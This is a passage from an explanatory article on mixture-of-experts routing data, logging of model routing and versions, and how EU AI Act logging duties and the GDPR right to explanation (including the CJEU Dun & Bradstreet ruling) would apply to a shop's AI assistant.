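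Chen and colleagues then tried to predict which attempts would succeed. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a prediction ranks a correct attempt above a wrong attempt at the same question, so guessing scores 0.5. They began with the text, counting how often each of 3,000 tokens occurred, and then added the internal readings:

| Reasoning effort | Token counts alone | Gain from hidden states | Gain from routing alone |
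|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.584 | 0.135 | 0.128 |
| Medium | 0.586 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| High | 0.730 | 0.096 | 0.093 |

The routing data improved predictions almost as much as the hidden states did, and differences between individual attempts were enough to produce this improvement. But this does not prove that routing contains information missing from the text. Token counts discard word order, so a sound proof and a useless rearrangement of its words have the same counts. A person or a language model that read the attempt might predict its success just as well as the routing data. Chen and colleagues leave such comparisons to future work.

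Part of the agreement between routing and the readings also comes from word use. After the researchers accounted for token counts and length, routing explained about 8 per cent of the remaining variation in the readings. That share fell to between 1 and 2 per cent when they swapped routing data between attempts at the same question, so a small part seems specific to the attempt.

Using R64 to pick one of 64 attempts gave gpt-oss-20b an average accuracy of 60.1 per cent, a modest gain over the 57.5 per cent for a random pick and well below the 71.7 per cent for a majority vote. The researchers caution that the readings do not predict the outcome before the model has committed to an answer.

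To test whether expert choices influence the output, researchers changed the router's scores during generation. In one experiment, they favoured experts associated with splitting a problem into cases. Accuracy fell from 38 per cent to zero, and 98 per cent of the attempts reached the length limit. An equally strong change to unrelated experts hurt accuracy just as much, so the fall alone doesn't show what these particular experts do. However, the targeted change also made the model list case after case, with 100 "Case" headings in one attempt. This happened in none of the 160 comparison attempts.

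In a second experiment, the researchers suppressed a group of experts that the model used unusually often in the middle of failed attempts. This shortened the text by 46 tokens on average, while the comparison change lengthened it by 48. The experiments were small, but they suggest that changing the use of a group of experts over a long stretch of text can affect how the model reasons. This is compatible with finding that removing one expert at one position has little effect.

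### When a router chooses between whole models

A service can also route whole requests, for example by sending easy questions to a small, cheap model and difficult ones to a larger model. For a prompt of 1,276 tokens, the routers inside Qwen3-30B-A3B make 61,248 selections, one for each token and layer. A router between models may make just one, and its log entry is much easier to read. Here is an invented entry for the question about order 4417:

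| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Estimated difficulty | 0.34 |
| Rule | Use the large model at 0.50 or above |
| Model that answered | shop-small, weights version 12 |
| Reason for any change of model | none |

The entry identifies the weights that produced every token of the answer. An engineer can also test whether the choice mattered by sending the same request, with the same retrieved passages and tool results, to the large model. If both models repeatedly answer yes, the routing probably made no difference. If the large model answers no, the routing affected the answer, but the engineer still does not know why the small model answered yes.

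Anyone who knows the difficulty estimate can use the rule to predict the router's decision. If the estimate comes from a fixed formula, such as the number of words, they can also work out which model would receive a different question. But if a neural network produces the estimate, they can't tell from the number 0.34 why the network chose it, and a small change in wording might push the estimate above 0.50.

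Error rates from the log do not show which model is better, because the large model receives the harder questions. To compare them, the shop would have to send both models the same random sample of questions.

Logging the model's name may also not be enough. RadixArk's software spreads test questions over many copies of a model while training keeps updating the weights. If one copy still has old weights, the test score mixes two versions without any error message. When a separate group of copies runs the tests, the software first checks each copy's reported version against the expected one. During training, a single long conversation can contain text from several versions. A shop updates its models less often, but a conversation that continues during an update could also mix versions, so the log needs the version for each model call.

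The software may also depart from its usual rule, such as when the large model is unavailable. RadixArk's system normally sends all requests in a conversation to the same copy, and it stops with an error if a request lacks the identifier this requires. The developers rejected an automatic fallback partly because the logs would not explain it. A shop would probably prefer a reply from the small model to an error, but it can record that the large model was unavailable. Without that entry, an investigator who sees a difficulty of 0.80 and an answer from the small model might look for a fault in the routing rule.

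## How European law separates logs from explanations

The European Union's 2024 AI Act treats keeping logs and explaining decisions as separate duties. Companies must keep logs so that they can monitor their systems. People can ask for an explanation of certain decisions, but the Act does not give them a right to read the logs.

Both duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some of these are parts of products such as medical devices. The others are for sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment, exam marking and credit scoring. In the table, the provider is the company that develops the system and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

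| Article | Who must act | Duty | For whom or what | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | Detecting risks and monitoring | The system's lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control | The same | At least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control | The same | At least six months |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | The affected person, on request | No period stated |

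### What the log is for

The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires that logs be able to capture events that help to identify risky situations or substantial changes to the system, to monitor the system after it goes on sale and to monitor it in use. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces against a database. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. Providers of other systems have to work out which events are relevant.

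A technical standard could help with that choice. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been developing one for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which was still a draft in 2025. The Act presumes that a company complies if it follows a European standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, so the international text would have legal force in Europe only after Europe adopted and listed it.

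The law firm activeMind.legal's copy of Article 19 and the European Commission's text of *Article 26* both require logs to be kept for at least six months. The retention period must suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially data protection law, can change it. Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

### What an affected person can ask for

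Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, a person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision that a deployer takes based on the output of an Annex III system, unless the system is used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Suppose a bank clerk rejects a loan after reading a model's recommendation. The log can show that the recommendation was on the clerk's screen, but not whether the clerk would have rejected the loan without it. Article 86 does not define the system's "role", so a bank might describe only the step at which it used the model. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that the explanation must go further and let people challenge the decision effectively.

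Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Partly for this reason, AlgoSoc expects the article to have a limited effect alongside the older right in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

### When the duties start

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the logging duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk products. One reason it gives is that technical standards were late.

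The amending law does not postpone Article 86, so its wording implies that the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in an earlier consumer manual from Austria's Sozialministerium (2025). The right may have little practical effect before December 2027, however, because the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk. A court could interpret these provisions differently.

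The Act also exempts providers and deployers of systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin, until the system's design changes significantly. If the system is intended for public authorities, they must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Replacing the language model inside an assistant would probably count as a significant change, but the amending law does not include that example.

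### A refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted the older GDPR right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer known as CK a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, found her insufficiently creditworthy. Her score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case.

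The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain more, and the company went to court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from doing so. In October 2019, a federal court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving CK enough information, or at least by not justifying why it withheld more.

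The company still disclosed nothing further, and the City of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling. CK challenged this refusal before Vienna's administrative court, which had to decide exactly what the company owed her. An expert appointed by that court drew up a minimum list:

- the personal data behind the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value she had received for each factor
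- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted her to receive a list of the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information. The Vienna court believed a check was possible only if the expert's minimum information was disclosed.

In its digest of the case, the CJEU describes a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement.

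The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds that the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. As a hypothetical example, the company might tell CK that she would have passed with the same income but a different address. She could understand this counterfactual without seeing the formula.

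A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. The Austrian rule that normally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

### From a credit score to an execution log

The judgment concerns credit scoring, so applying it to a language model's log is an inference. A full trace describes every recorded step in detail and is usually much harder to understand than a scoring formula, so a company probably could not satisfy the GDPR by sending it to a customer. The company could still use the trace as evidence for a shorter explanation.

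The words "actually applied" also seem to require a faithful explanation, not just a plausible one. With a scoring formula, a company can change one input and calculate the new score. No readable formula connects a language model's prompt to its answer, so the company has to run the model again to state what different data would have changed, and can't rely only on the model's own account of its reasons.

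The stricter reading of "procedure and principles" fits the CJEU's words better, although the court did not have to consider a system whose owner cannot state the rule. A company could argue that the phrase means only the general design, for example that the assistant compares the order status with the cancellation policy, and that no experiment is therefore necessary. But if the model had not used the policy in this case, the company would be describing a principle that it did not apply.

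### The order request under both duties

The shop's assistant is probably not a high-risk system, because Annex III does not list answering questions about orders. Its original answer also gave the customer what she wanted. To see what the duties would require, suppose that the Act did cover the assistant, the order lookup returned "shipped", the assistant refused to cancel order 4417, and no one reviewed the refusal.

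The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, if they have legal or similarly significant effects. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that the CJEU interprets this broadly. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, a credit score counted as a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. The rule might therefore still apply to a shop where an employee approves whatever the assistant recommends. It is debatable whether being unable to cancel an order is significant enough, but the sum need not be large, since CK's contract would have cost €10 a month.

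The next table gives an assessment of each log entry. Article 12 leaves open which events to log, so the middle column is a judgement about which entries would help with monitoring.

| Log entry | Useful for the logging duty | Useful for answering the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call: "shipped" | Yes, it can reveal outdated order data | Yes, with a test of its effect |
| Retrieved policy | Yes, if the log identifies the version | Yes, with a test of its effect |
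| Note about the March refund | Yes, a false note can cause repeated errors | Yes, it is her personal data |
| Answer | Yes | Yes, it is the decision |
| Number of cached tokens | Only with the configuration that computed the vectors | No |
| Chosen experts, cached vectors | Probably not | No |

For monitoring, the shop should also log the time, the versions of the model and its software, and any intervention by an employee. OpenTelemetry's default settings would probably be inadequate because they leave out the text.

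To answer the customer, the shop also needs experiments. It could run the request 20 times with the status "packed" and 20 times without the note about the refund. If the results were clear, it could write:

"We refused to cancel your order because our system listed it as shipped, and our policy allows cancellation only before shipping. The assistant also received a note about your refund in March. When we repeated your request with the status 'packed', the assistant allowed the cancellation every time. Removing the note made no difference."

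From this reply, the customer knows which fact to dispute if the parcel was still in the warehouse. She also learns about the March note, which matters because the CJEU requires the shop to explain which personal data it used. The log alone shows that the note entered the prompt, but if "used" means that the note affected the refusal, the shop needs the second experiment.

The shop could avoid most of this work by having ordinary software compare the status with the policy and make the decision. The software's rule would then be the principle actually applied, and the shop could explain it without running the model again. The language model would only have to interpret the question and phrase the reply.

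### Personal data and trade secrets in the log

A log detailed enough for such experiments contains the customer's messages, her order history and perhaps her neighbour's address. It may also contain instructions to the model that the shop wants to keep secret. The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data no longer than necessary, so the shop can't store everything just in case someone complains.

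Long-term memory makes the conflict worse. In the earlier invented example, the assistant wrongly rewrote a delivery note in March. Suppose that in October it sends a parcel to the wrong address because of that note. If the shop kept logs for only six months, it would already have deleted the record of the rewrite, and the October log would show only that the assistant had accurately retrieved an incorrect note. A system with long-term memory may need to keep a short history of each note for as long as it uses the note.

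A shop could store the text separately from the rest of the log, restrict access to it and delete it earlier. If the main log contains only hashes of the text, its tamper-evident chain stays intact after the deletion, though Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not require tamper-evident logs. Once the text is deleted, however, the shop could no longer repeat her request.

The phrase "under their control" creates another gap. If the shop rents its model from another company, the shop may hold the prompts and tool calls while the other company holds the cache records. Under Article 86, the customer can ask only the shop for an explanation. Rerunning the original request also requires the original model, and none of the four articles requires anyone to keep an old model available. Even the simpler duty to keep logs may be difficult to meet. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists proof of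 monitoring and log retention among the gaps in deployers' evidence.

The CJEU's procedure for trade secrets is workable here. The shop could give the customer the short explanation and submit the secret instructions and full trace to the authority, which would decide whether she may see more. The authority would need someone who can interpret the trace, and perhaps access to the model to check the shop's experiments.
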